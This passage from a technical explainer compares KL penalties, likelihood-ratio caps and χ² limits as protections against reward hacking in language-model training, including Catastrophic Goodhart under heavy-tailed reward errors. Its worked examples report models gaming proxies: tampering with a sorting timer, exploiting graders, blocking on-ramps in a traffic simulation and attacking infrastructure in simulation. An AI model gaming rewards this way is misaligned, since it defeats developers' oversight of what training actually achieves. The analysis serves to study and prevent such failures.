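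These are worst cases, not predictions of what training will do. A model that uses most of its KL budget on useful behavior has less left for exploits. But a developer can't tell from the KL alone how the budget was used.

Averaging over prompts makes the reading even less informative. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) considers the worst policy within a KL budget of the model it trains, and it sets that budget as an average over prompts. A seemingly strict average KL budget of 0.07 nats from the reference model would allow about 7 nats on 1% of prompts if the model matched the reference model on the rest.

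The same distinction between the two limits appears in research on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" one that never trained on a particular work. If the largest log-ratio between them is small, the model can't reproduce the work much more often than the safe model would. If only the average log-ratio is small, the log-ratio must also be almost always close to its average, and the probability that it isn't is added to the bound on how often the model reproduces the work.

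The exploit example violates this condition badly. The log-ratio is 13.2 on the 55% of responses that use the exploit and −0.8 on the rest, and never near its average of 6.9. So it would help developers to look at the whole distribution of log-ratios in a trained model's output, not just the mean. This would catch an exploit used in 55% of responses but could easily miss one used in 0.1%.

If the base model assigns a response zero probability, a KL budget rules it out as strictly as a cap does, because using it at all would make the divergence infinite. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) cites this as an advantage of KL over total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved in total. A 1% limit on total variation would let a model spend 1% of its responses on something the base model never does. However, language models ordinarily give every possible response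 at least a tiny probability, so this protection rarely applies in its exact form.

Ganguly and Křetínský regard the same property as a "blind spot". When they increased the loss from a zero-probability disaster from 50 to 1,000, EVaR didn't change. Their distributions describe how the environment might behave, so leaving out a possible disaster is dangerous. In reward training, the distributions describe what the model may do, so it is good if the limit rules a disaster out.

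### KL penalties as robustness to an adversary

A KL penalty, as opposed to a budget, comes with its own guarantee about hidden costs. Let Δ(y) be a hidden cost chosen by an adversary, who must satisfy

E0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

Then the penalized objective equals the policy's true reward under the worst such cost:

Eπ[r] − β · KL(π‖π0) = the minimum over allowed Δ of Eπ[r − Δ].

This follows from substituting Δ for X and 1/β for t in the identity behind EVaR. The constraint makes the first logarithm at most zero, so Eπ[Δ] is at most β · KL(π‖π0). The adversary reaches this maximum with Δ(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π0(y)), whose average under π is the KL penalty. This choice satisfies the constraint because the likelihood ratio averages 1 under the base model.

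Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) derive this constraint and this worst-case loss, along with versions for other divergences, in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that training with any convex penalty is equivalent to training against an adversary who alters the reward, where the penalty determines how heavily the adversary is penalized for each alteration. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) starts with a set of possible rewards and derives the penalty that protects against them. Liu and colleagues require the adversary to keep the true reward correlated with the proxy, which leads to a penalty based on χ² divergence instead.

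So a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward that satisfy the constraint. If an event has base probability p, a hidden cost above β · ln(1/p) on that event is enough to violate the constraint. In the sorting example with β = 1, the limit for tampering is ln 100, or about 4.6, but the hidden cost is 10. At the optimum, the penalized objective is 1.25 and the true reward is 0.27.

At that optimum, the adversary does the most damage by subtracting 2.75 from the value of tampering and 0.75 from that of the fast program, while adding hidden benefits of 0.25 to the slow program and 1.25 to the broken one. Every response is then worth 1.25, so no other policy would do better against these changes. Brekelmans and colleagues show that this equality holds at the optimum of a KL penalty but not for suboptimal policies, although the guarantee applies to both.

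The hidden benefits are not optional for the adversary. The constraint implies that Δ averages zero or less under the base model, so costs in one place require benefits in another. When there are only costs, as in Taylor's game, the same identity gives a slightly different guarantee for a cost c:

true reward ≥ Eπ[r] − β · KL(π‖π0) − β · ln E0[exp(c/β)].

If the cost is β · ln(1/p) on an event of probability p and zero elsewhere, the last term is less than 0.7β. Above that cost, the last term grows almost one for one with the cost, so the penalty covers costs only up to about β · ln(1/p).

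Under Taylor's assumption that the average cost is at most k, the same event can have a cost as high as k/p. With β = 0.1 and k = 0.001, the two compare as follows.

| Base probability of the event | Cost covered by the KL penalty | Cost permitted by the bound on the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 1.4 | 1,000 |

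The KL penalty allows for larger errors on common responses, and the bound on the mean allows for much larger errors on rare ones. Suppose the one-in-a-million exploit actually has a cost of 1,000. The KL guarantee then subtracts about 999 from the penalized objective, which makes it too weak to be useful. The corresponding guarantee for a cap is the average proxy reward minus the CVaR of the cost, which is 0.01 when M = 10.

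A developer choosing between the limits is therefore judging how harm relates to rarity. If the worst a response can do is give a wrong answer to a math problem, the possible harm is small and a logarithmic allowance may be enough. Assuming that harm is limited in this way seems wrong for agents that can attack outside infrastructure, as the model trained by Qi and colleagues did in simulation. Such an attack may be very rare in the base model, but its rarity doesn't make the harm small.

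### KL-based estimates of uncertain rewards

The adversary can also act on the reward of a single response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a reward model that gives a distribution of possible rewards for each response, for example from an ensemble of separately trained models. An adversary shifts this distribution toward low rewards and pays β for each nat of KL divergence from the original. The worst case is

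robust reward = −β · ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the possible rewards for that response. Training then uses this number in place of the ordinary proxy reward and keeps the usual KL penalty on the policy.

The formula connects several rules that researchers had used separately to combine an ensemble's scores. It approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

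Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at 0. The mean is 0.8. The robust reward is 0.70 with β = 1 and 0.16 with β = 0.1, so at the lower setting the two scores of 0 almost determine the result. The normal approximation with β = 0.1 gives −0.09, which is below any score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues warn about this effect but still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, which give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

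The paper uses the same β for the reward adversary and the policy's KL penalty, which it describes as a convenience. Raising β holds the policy closer to the base model but also makes the reward estimate less pessimistic. It makes some sense to be more pessimistic about rewards when the policy has more freedom, but the two could be set separately.

One can also handle an uncertain reward without pessimism, by following the Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty and averaging over the uncertainty. The signs in the formula then flip, and the effective reward is higher than the mean. This makes a response more attractive when one reward model scores it very high and the others score it low, which works against preventing reward hacking.

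The method's main limitation is that it works only when the ten models disagree. If they all overrate an exploit equally, the variance is zero and the robust reward is the inflated score. A limit on the policy's distance from the base model still applies when every model makes the same error. For rewards with heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR as an alternative, which amounts to constraining the reward adversary with a cap instead of a KL penalty.

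### The implicit cap from bounded rewards

The best argument for a KL penalty is that its optimum can satisfy a cap on the likelihood ratio without a separate constraint. At the optimum, the ratio is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base model. If every reward lies between 0 and R, then Z is at least 1, so the ratio is at most exp(R/β).

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the likelihood ratio can be at most e^(R/β) = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The probability of the one-in-a-million exploit could then reach at most 2.2%, compared with 0.1% under a cap of 1,000 and 55% under a budget of 6.9 nats. To guarantee that the ratio never exceeds M, β must be at least R/ln M. With R = 1, that is 0.14 for M = 1,000 and 0.43 for M = 10.

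The true ratio is often much lower than exp(R/β), because Z is often much larger than 1. For example, a grader might give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with a base model that passes 10% of the time. With β = 0.1, the optimum makes every passing response just under 10 times as likely and nearly eliminates failures, which is almost exactly what the quantilizer with M = 10 does. If the one-in-a-million exploit is among the passing responses, its probability rises only to about one in 100,000. With pass-or-fail rewards, the exact optimum of a KL penalty is about as safe as capping the ratio at one over the base model's pass rate.

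The protection is weakest on hard prompts. If the base model passes only by using the exploit, and does so one time in a million, the optimum at β = 0.1 uses the exploit about 2.2% of the time. At β = 0.01, the limit exp(R/β) is e¹⁰⁰, and the optimum uses the exploit almost every time. A cap of 10 would still limit the exploit to one in 100,000 responses, but the model would keep failing the prompt.

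The results above describe the exact optimum, and a policy can score almost as well while breaking the implicit cap. By the identity for the penalized objective, any policy falls short of the best possible score by β times its KL divergence from the optimum. In the earlier example of a prompt with a 10% pass rate, with β = 0.1, the optimum scores 0.77 and uses the exploit once in 100,000 responses. A policy that uses the exploit 10% of the time, and otherwise copies the optimum, scores 0.69. Its likelihood ratio on the exploit is 100,000, well above the implicit cap of 22,000. Training to within about 10% of the best possible score therefore doesn't ensure that the cap holds.

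Training also has to estimate the penalty from samples, which seldom include rare responses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a batch of B responses from the base model misses an event of probability μ with probability (1 − μ)^B. For a one-in-a-million exploit and a batch of 1,000, that is 99.9%. A penalty computed on such a batch would carry almost no direct information about the exploit. Training usually computes the penalty on the trained model's own responses instead, so the penalty does reflect the exploit once the model starts to use it. By then the high proxy reward is also pushing the exploit's probability up, and the penalty will bring it back down only if training runs long enough and accurately enough.

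The implicit cap also depends on the scale of the reward. Some algorithms, including the original GRPO, rescale rewards within each group of responses, so the relevant R may not be the 1 that the grader awards. A learned reward model may have no upper limit on its scores, in which case there is no implicit cap even at the exact optimum.

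## When reward errors are heavy-tailed

When a reward model's scores have no upper limit, what a KL penalty can guarantee depends on how common extreme scores are among the base model's responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if extreme scores are common enough, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model while being no better than it.

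### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > t) that a quantity X exceeds t, for large t. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(at) · P(X > t) goes to infinity for every positive a. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while power laws, Student's t and the lognormal have heavy ones. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. A Pareto variable with P(X > t) = 1/t² (for t of at least 1) exceeds 10 once in a hundred draws and 1,000 once in a million.

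The distinction matters because the KL divergence required to make a rare response more common depends on its base probability p only through ln(1/p). If responses with a reward of t have probability e^(−t), then ln(1/p) is t, and the KL divergence grows linearly with the reward. If they have probability 1/t², then ln(1/p) is only 2·ln t, and the KL divergence per unit of reward falls toward zero as t grows.

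### High proxy reward for almost no KL

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some other distribution within the budget has a mean above the target.

To prove it, we can choose a threshold t and multiply the probability of every outcome above t by the same factor, so that their total probability becomes c/t. These outcomes all have a value of at least t, so they add about c or more to the mean. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm is eventually smaller than a·t for any positive a, so the KL divergence eventually drops below a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the increase in the mean stays at about c or more.

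In the Pareto example the mean is 2, and the outcomes above t average 2t. Raising the probability of exceeding a million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ therefore adds 10⁻⁵ × 2,000,000 = 20 to the mean. The KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.00015 nats, which is 10⁻⁵ · ln(10⁷) minus a small correction for the outcomes below a million. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires even less KL divergence.

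| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | Likelihood ratio | Added to the mean | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 thousand | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 10⁴ | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁷ | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 20 | 0.0000002 |

Raising the mean of an exponential distribution from 1 to 21 would require a KL divergence of about 17 nats, and raising the mean of a standard normal by the same 20 would require 200. With a limit of 0.00015 nats, neither mean could rise by as much as 0.02.

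EVaR is infinite here because every KL budget allows an unlimited mean. The penalized objective also has no maximum for any β, so a stronger penalty doesn't help.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, so one can multiply each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. One can then choose next-token probabilities that produce this distribution. Because responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, the divergence between the original and resulting models equals the divergence between their reward distributions, and Theorem 1 applies.

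By Theorem 2, if the true reward has a light tail, a policy close to the base in KL can't have a much higher average true reward. This also follows from the identity behind EVaR, because a light tail makes E0[exp(tv)] finite for small enough t. For a normally distributed true reward, the largest possible gain is √(2·KL) standard deviations, so the policy in the middle row of the table has gained 20 points of proxy reward but at most 0.017 standard deviations of true reward.

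Such a policy would also be hard to spot, since it behaves like the base model in all but one response in 100,000. It could be much worse than useless, because if the harms among the base model's responses are also heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 applies to them, and some policy within a tiny KL budget does arbitrarily large expected harm.

### Why light-tailed, independent errors are safer

Theorem 4 gives the favorable case. The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error (the hidden cost from earlier sections). If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward at the optimum of the KL-penalized objective grows without limit as β falls to zero.

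This is because the optimum's weight, exp(r/β), is the product of exp(v/β) and exp(error/β). If the error is independent of v, the second factor carries no information about v, so the optimum reweights true reward exactly as if the developer had trained on true reward with the same β. Suppose v and the error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. The true reward then rises by half as much as the proxy reward, whatever the value of β. With β = 1, the proxy reward rises by 2 and the true reward by 1, at a KL divergence of 1 nat from the base model. With β = 0.5, they rise by 4 and 2, at a KL divergence of 4 nats.

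The theorem's statement omits the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward v, though the surrounding text includes it. The assumption is essential because if the error were −2v, the proxy reward would be −v, and training would push true reward down. The tails also have to be lighter than exponential. With an exponential tail, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at small β, so no optimum exists.

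### What a cap changes

A cap of 1,000 rules out every policy in the Pareto table. The highest mean that a cap of M allows is the CVaR, the average of the top 1/M of the base distribution. In the Pareto example, the top 1/M starts at √M and averages 2√M, so a cap of 1,000 allows a mean of about 63. Any cap gives a finite limit as long as the base distribution has a finite mean, but the limit rises with the cap, and a cap of a million allows a mean of 2,000.

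In *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier online post on these results, Kwa and colleagues remark without proof that capping the odds ratio of each action "still results in positive utility", but their Theorem 5 shows that this may not mean much.

Theorem 5 replaces the KL penalty with conditioning: sampling from the base model and keeping only responses with a proxy reward of at least t. A quantilizer does the same thing, with M equal to one over the probability of reaching t. The theorem assumes that error and true reward are independent, that the error's tail is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and that the tail of true reward is sufficiently lighter. Under these assumptions, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches the base model's average as t rises.

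Suppose half the base model's responses are worth 1 and half are worth −1, and each has an independent error drawn from the Pareto distribution above. We can then calculate the quantilizer's results exactly.

| Cap M | Average proxy reward | Average error | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (base model) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 2.54 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 6.61 | 6.09 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.9 | 0.20 |
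| 1,000 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

To score 1,000, a good response needs an error of 999 and a bad one needs 1,001. Under a power law these errors are almost equally likely, so the high score is hardly any evidence of quality. The remark in the post holds here for every finite cap, because a good response always needs a slightly smaller error than a bad one. But true reward peaks at a cap of about 1.8, and a developer who loosened the cap to 1,000 would raise the proxy reward sharply while losing nearly all the gain in true reward. If the error isn't independent of true reward, the gain needn't be positive.

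Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors. If P(error > t + 1)/P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for a normal error, and true reward has no upper limit, then conditioning on ever higher proxy reward raises true reward without limit.

Exponential tails fall between the cases the two theorems cover. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes them for best-of-N, which draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The analysis assumes a bounded true reward and an independent error. As N grows, true reward rises to its maximum if the error is normal, returns to the base model's average if it is heavy-tailed, and plateaus if it follows a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. In the example above, true reward would plateau at 0.76 under a Laplace error with a scale of 1.

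In simulations by Kwa and colleagues with N up to 65,536, true reward rose at first for most heavy-tailed errors, then began to decline at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000. The decline can start much later. Gui and colleagues saw a decline by N = 512 for Student's t errors with up to 6 degrees of freedom, but with 30 degrees of freedom true reward was still rising at 512, even though in theory it must eventually fall.

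A cap has one clear advantage over a KL penalty when rewards are heavy-tailed. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the responses, so stretching the reward scale doesn't change its behavior. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) stretched the scale by raising the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while preserving the ranking. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty, its score from a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for true reward, rose and then collapsed.

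When they replaced KL with Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, the score generally rose and leveled off. Rényi divergence equals KL at order 1 and the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio at infinite order. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of changing the divergence, because all the runs used β = 1. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence of the same policy, so changing the divergence also strengthened the penalty.

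### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They gave the models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic base model.

The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and were harder to interpret. The Hill estimator, which settles at 1/a when a tail falls like t^(−a), was near 0.20 for the highest values but fluctuated for lower ones. A steady 0.20 would have indicated a power law with an exponent of 5.

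Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran a search that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. Using that sequence in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only 0.026, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. Neither the samples nor the search found anything like the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that Theorem 1 needs.

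Later measurements mostly agree. *BEACON* (2025) found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal for both correct and incorrect responses, apart from some low outliers. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) drew 5,000 samples for each of two partial solutions to a competition math problem. The body of the Skywork-Reward-V2 score distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely fit a normal curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) scored 8,192 responses to each prompt with the reward model it treats as the true reward. For all four example prompts, the scores had negative skew, so the longer tail was on the low side.

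Researchers use "heavy-tailed" in different senses. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) rescale rewards to between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. Because these rewards are bounded, they can't cause catastrophic Goodhart in the sense of Theorem 1.

Estimates of tail shape are also fragile. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, notes that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a parametric model of the tail or test the stability of its parameters. Zhou's own experiments used toxicity scores. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, the tail index (which is positive for power laws and zero for exponential-type tails) seemed to differ by 0.28 between two conditions. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Scores expressed as probabilities looked heavy-tailed, with an index of about 0.9 to 1.2, but the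 heavy tails disappeared when Zhou converted the scores to log-odds.

A bigger problem is that 16,000 samples reveal very little about an exploit that the base model uses once in a million responses. Gui and colleagues show that changing the true quality of the top fraction δ of responses changes the result of best-of-N by at most N·δ times the range of true reward. A pool of responses therefore can't show that selection is safe when N exceeds the size of the pool.

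Optimization can also find high scores that ordinary sampling misses. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model directly through its tokens, where nonsensical text can score very highly. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than normal, and a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. This shows that a reward model can have extreme errors that don't appear on ordinary responses. It doesn't show that the base model's tail was heavy, because the scores came from the trained policy.

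### How likely is catastrophic Goodhart?

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that developers can avoid the unlimited rewards of Theorem 1 by bounding or clipping the reward. If proxy rewards span a range R, a policy within K nats of the base model can raise its average proxy reward by at most R·√(K/2), so a tiny divergence allows only a tiny gain. Pass-or-fail graders already give bounded rewards.

The bound has to be reasonably close to ordinary scores, though. If the Pareto rewards were clipped at 1,000, a policy could still raise its average reward by about 10 with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, when the base model's average is 2. Clipping can also distort the goal. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would get the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Bounding the proxy also does not bound the harm that a high-scoring response can do.

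Another reply is that the theorems prove bad policies exist but don't show that training finds them. Many other policies also score well on the proxy. Kwa and colleagues accept this. They think that under a fixed KL penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, which leaves room for real gains. They are more worried about a fixed limit on KL divergence. Once the proxy reward is huge, making the hacks more severe raises it further without increasing KL, while using KL to improve real quality raises it comparatively little. In that case they expect true reward to end up near the base level, though their argument is a toy model rather than a proof.

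Training also has to sample the extreme responses. In the Pareto example, only one in a trillion of the base model's responses scores above a million, so a training run would almost certainly not sample one at the start. A commenter on the post argued that rewards large enough to distort training should be easy to catch as outliers. In reply, Kwa and colleagues changed their claim that detection could be "impossible" to "difficult".

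But training can reach the tail gradually. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often a response used the word "the", and adjusted the KL penalty toward a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later, its responses consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. The error was designed to cause this failure and the rewards weren't clipped, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

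The weakest assumption on the optimistic side is that error is independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when true reward lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, but very high proxy scores come almost entirely from the middling responses, because only they have errors. In the limit, true reward approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because a normal error still favors the best of the middling responses. Under independence, true reward would grow without limit. Gui and colleagues show that the result can be worse than the base model. If normal errors have the largest variance on the worst responses, the highest proxy scores eventually come from those responses.

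Real reward models show signs of this pattern. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more, so incorrect responses could make up most of the top scorers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found that best-of-N accuracy on grade-school math problems rose and then fell as N grew. Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce that fall, so the errors must have had a different distribution or depended on correctness.

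Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the top eighth of responses by score was less often correct than the average response. One involved a 7B Starling model, from the family in which Kwa and colleagues had found light tails. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 lowered the rate of correct answers by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing one at random. The spread of scores in the tail predicted these failures poorly, so developers need to check the true quality of the highest-scoring responses as well as the shape of the score distribution.

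## Matching the limit to what is known about reward error

A cap suits a developer who knows only the average size of the proxy's errors under the base model. A developer who has compared the proxy with the true reward on a sample of responses may also know the average squared error, or how closely the two rewards correlate. Knowing either can justify a looser limit, usually one on χ² divergence, which is the average likelihood ratio over the trained model's responses, minus one.

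### How the error determines the limit

Let w(y) = π(y)/π0(y) be the likelihood ratio, and let d(y) = r(y) − v(y) be the proxy's error, which is negative where the proxy underrates a response. The policy's average error is E0[w · d], because weighting the base model's responses by w turns them into the policy's. Hölder's inequality separates the two factors:

E0[w · |d|] ≤ (E0[w^a])^(1/a) · (E0[|d|^b])^(1/b), where 1/a + 1/b = 1.

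The first factor depends on how far the policy has moved from the base model, and the second depends on the proxy's errors on base-model responses. The developer chooses b based on what they know about those errors, and b determines a.

If the developer knows the mean absolute error, b = 1 and a is infinite. The first factor becomes the largest likelihood ratio, and the bound is Taylor's M · k. If the developer knows the mean squared error, a and b are both 2, and E0[w²] is 1 + χ². If all errors are below a known ceiling, b is infinite and the first factor is 1 for every policy, so limiting the policy does not tighten the bound.

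KL divergence doesn't correspond to any value of a. It fits a condition slightly weaker than a ceiling on the error, which is that large errors are rare enough for the average of exp(|d|/β) to be finite. The identity behind EVaR then gives the bound.

| Known about the base model's responses | Matching limit | Policy's average error is at most | Largest error possible on an event of probability p |
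| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute error ≤ k | Likelihood ratio ≤ M | M · k | k/p |
| Mean squared error ≤ ε² | χ² ≤ C | ε · √(1 + C) | ε/√p |
| E0[exp(\|d\|/β)] ≤ A | KL ≤ K | β · (K + ln A) | β · ln(A/p) |
| Every error ≤ L | None | L | L |

The last column shows how much each assumption rules out. With k and ε both equal to 0.1, a one-in-a-million response could have an error of 100,000 under the first assumption and 100 under the second.

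The three limits also form a sequence. Zhang and colleagues explain that the Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²) and that Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises. So the KL divergence is at most ln(1 + χ²), which is at most ln M under a cap of M. The last step holds because χ² is the average ratio minus one and no ratio exceeds M, so χ² is at most M − 1.

Assumptions between these rows are also possible. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, measure error by (1/t) · ln E0[exp(t · d²)], which approaches the mean squared error as t goes to zero and the largest squared error as t grows. By the EVaR identity, the policy's mean squared error is at most this quantity plus KL/t. So a KL limit can work with squared errors only if the developer can bound their exponential average.

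### The χ² bound

The likelihood ratio averages 1 under the base model, so we can subtract the averages from both factors without changing the difference between the policy's error and the base model's:

Eπ[d] − E0[d] = E0[(w − 1) · (d − E0[d])] ≤ √(χ² · Var0(d)).

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which is Hölder's with both exponents equal to 2, and E0[(w − 1)²] is χ². The policy's mean error therefore exceeds the base model's by at most the square root of the product of χ² and the error's variance. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves the version without subtracted averages, which has 1 + χ² in place of χ² and the error's mean square in place of its variance.

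In the sorting example, KL divergence was nearly the same for Model 1 (0.19 nats) and Model 2 (0.17 nats). Their χ² divergences differ more, at 0.78 and 0.375. The hidden cost of 10 on tampering has a variance of 0.99 under the base model, so by the bound, the average hidden cost can rise by at most 0.88 for Model 1 and 0.61 for Model 2. The actual increases are 0.8 and 0.1.

A cap of 1,000 permits a χ² of at most 999. A χ² limit set at that value falls between the other two limits for the exploit examples used earlier.

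| Base probability of the exploit | Most allowed by M = 1,000 | Most allowed by χ² = 999 | Most allowed by 6.9 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a thousand | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3.2% | 55% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 36% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 0.003% | 27% |

Making one of the rarer exploits a thousand times less likely in the base model lowers its worst-case probability by a factor of a thousand under the cap and about 32 under χ².

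If only the mean squared error is known, no other measure of distance does better than χ². Given any policy, an adversary can make the error proportional to the likelihood ratio, which raises the policy's average error to exactly ε · √(1 + χ²). Taylor's adversary puts the whole error allowance where the ratio is largest, but an adversary limited in squared error has to spread it out, because squaring makes a large error on a rare response use up too much of the allowance.

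### Proxies that correlate with true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses χ² to define and prevent reward hacking. The paper calls a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with true reward on the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes rewards that were bad from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, but allows a proxy to be very wrong about behavior that the base policy rarely shows.

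One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. A policy trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the highway fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

Their guarantee follows from the χ² bound. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call them r′ and v′. Then r′ = ρ · v′ + u, where the remainder u has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². Under a new policy, u can average at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), so

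Eπ[v′] ≥ (1/ρ) · (Eπ[r′] − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)).

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved true reward. Liu and colleagues find the exact worst case by splitting v′ instead of r′:

Eπ[v′] ≥ ρ · Eπ[r′] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − Eπ[r′]²).

The last root contains a subtraction because a policy has to move some distance just to raise the proxy, and the adversary can't exploit that part of the move without breaking the required correlation.

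In the sorting example, the correlation is 0.49. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees that Model 2 gains at least 0.12 in true reward, and Liu and colleagues' formula guarantees at least 0.15. The actual gain is 0.42. For Model 1, the two formulas allow losses of up to 0.30 and 0.24, and the actual loss is 0.24, so tampering with the timer is almost the worst flaw possible at a correlation of 0.49.

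But the developer has to know the correlation, and an estimate from a sample can be wrong, as it can for k. In this example, a sample with no tampering would give a correlation of 1, which implies that training needs no limit.

#### Limiting visited states

For agents that take many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues limit changes in the states an agent visits as well as the actions it chooses. They compare policies by occupancy measure, the share of time (discounted, so that later steps count less) that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response, limiting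 action probabilities is equivalent to limiting the occupancy measure.

An occupancy measure has no simple formula, so the ratio is estimated from the output of a second network, trained to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

| Environment | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
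| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

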